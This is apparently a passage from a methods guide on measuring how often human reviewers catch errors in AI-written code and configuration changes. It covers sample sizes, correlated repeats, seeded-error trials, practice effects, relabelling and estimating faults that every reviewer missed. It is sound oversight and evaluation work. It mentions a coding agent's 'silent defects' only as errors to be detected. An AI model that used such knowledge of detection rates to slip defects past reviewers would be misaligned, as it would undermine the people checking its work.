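A team needs about 96 errors to estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5. For separate 10-point estimates on rule-breaking and intent errors, it needs about 96 of each. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a rise in detection from 30 to 50 percent, it needs about 93 errors before the change in practice and 93 after.

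These numbers assume that every result is independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of running an AI reviewer on eight cases, with three repeats each. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treated as 24 independent results, the difference is significant (p = 0.017). But repeats of the same case usually agreed, and when Kwon counted each case as one result, p rose to 0.0625. The comparison needed 12 to 25 cases, and more repeats of the same eight would not have solved the problem.

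The same applies when several people review the same fault. If five people review each fault and their results on a given fault have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2 times as many reviews, or about 211 reviews across 42 different faults.

### How such a trial can mislead

Seeding errors for a trial makes errors more common than usual. Suppose a team handles 1,000 changes in a quarter, 50 of them wrong, and adds 96 seeded errors and 96 correct counterparts. The share of wrong changes rises from 5 to 12 percent, and if the low-prevalence effect applies to review, reviewers will catch a larger share of them than they normally do. Spreading the trial over a year limits the share of wrong changes to about 7 percent. Telling reviewers about the trial could also make them more careful.

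Reviewers may improve with practice too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants recognised a coding agent's silent defects significantly more often in the second round than in the first. A team that measures detection, introduces a new tool and measures again could credit the tool with improvement that came from practice. It can avoid this by giving the tool to a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two halves over the same period.

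Some of the labels will be wrong. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the 90 code changes in their test of Claude models, they relabelled 11. Eight supposedly wrong changes were acceptable, and three supposedly correct ones contained a real fault. They rechecked every label because rechecking only the ones a reviewer disagreed with could change the results only in the reviewer's favour. For a seeded configuration error, the equivalent check is to have someone confirm from the request alone that the seeded version is wrong and its counterpart is right.

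A trial also covers only faults that somebody thought to plant. To learn about real errors, a team can have two people review the same changes separately and compare what they find. If they work independently and find errors independently, the number that both miss is:

(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that the formula's estimate is only a lower limit when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers with the original detection rates from the worked example would find 12.6 errors in common, and each would find another 11.4 that the other missed. The formula then estimates that both missed 10.3 errors, but the true number is 14.6.

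*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes another source of evidence, a record of how people reviewed each piece of AI-written work and when its defects were found. Such a record covers real errors without anyone having to plant them but, like a project's history, leaves out defects that nobody noticed.
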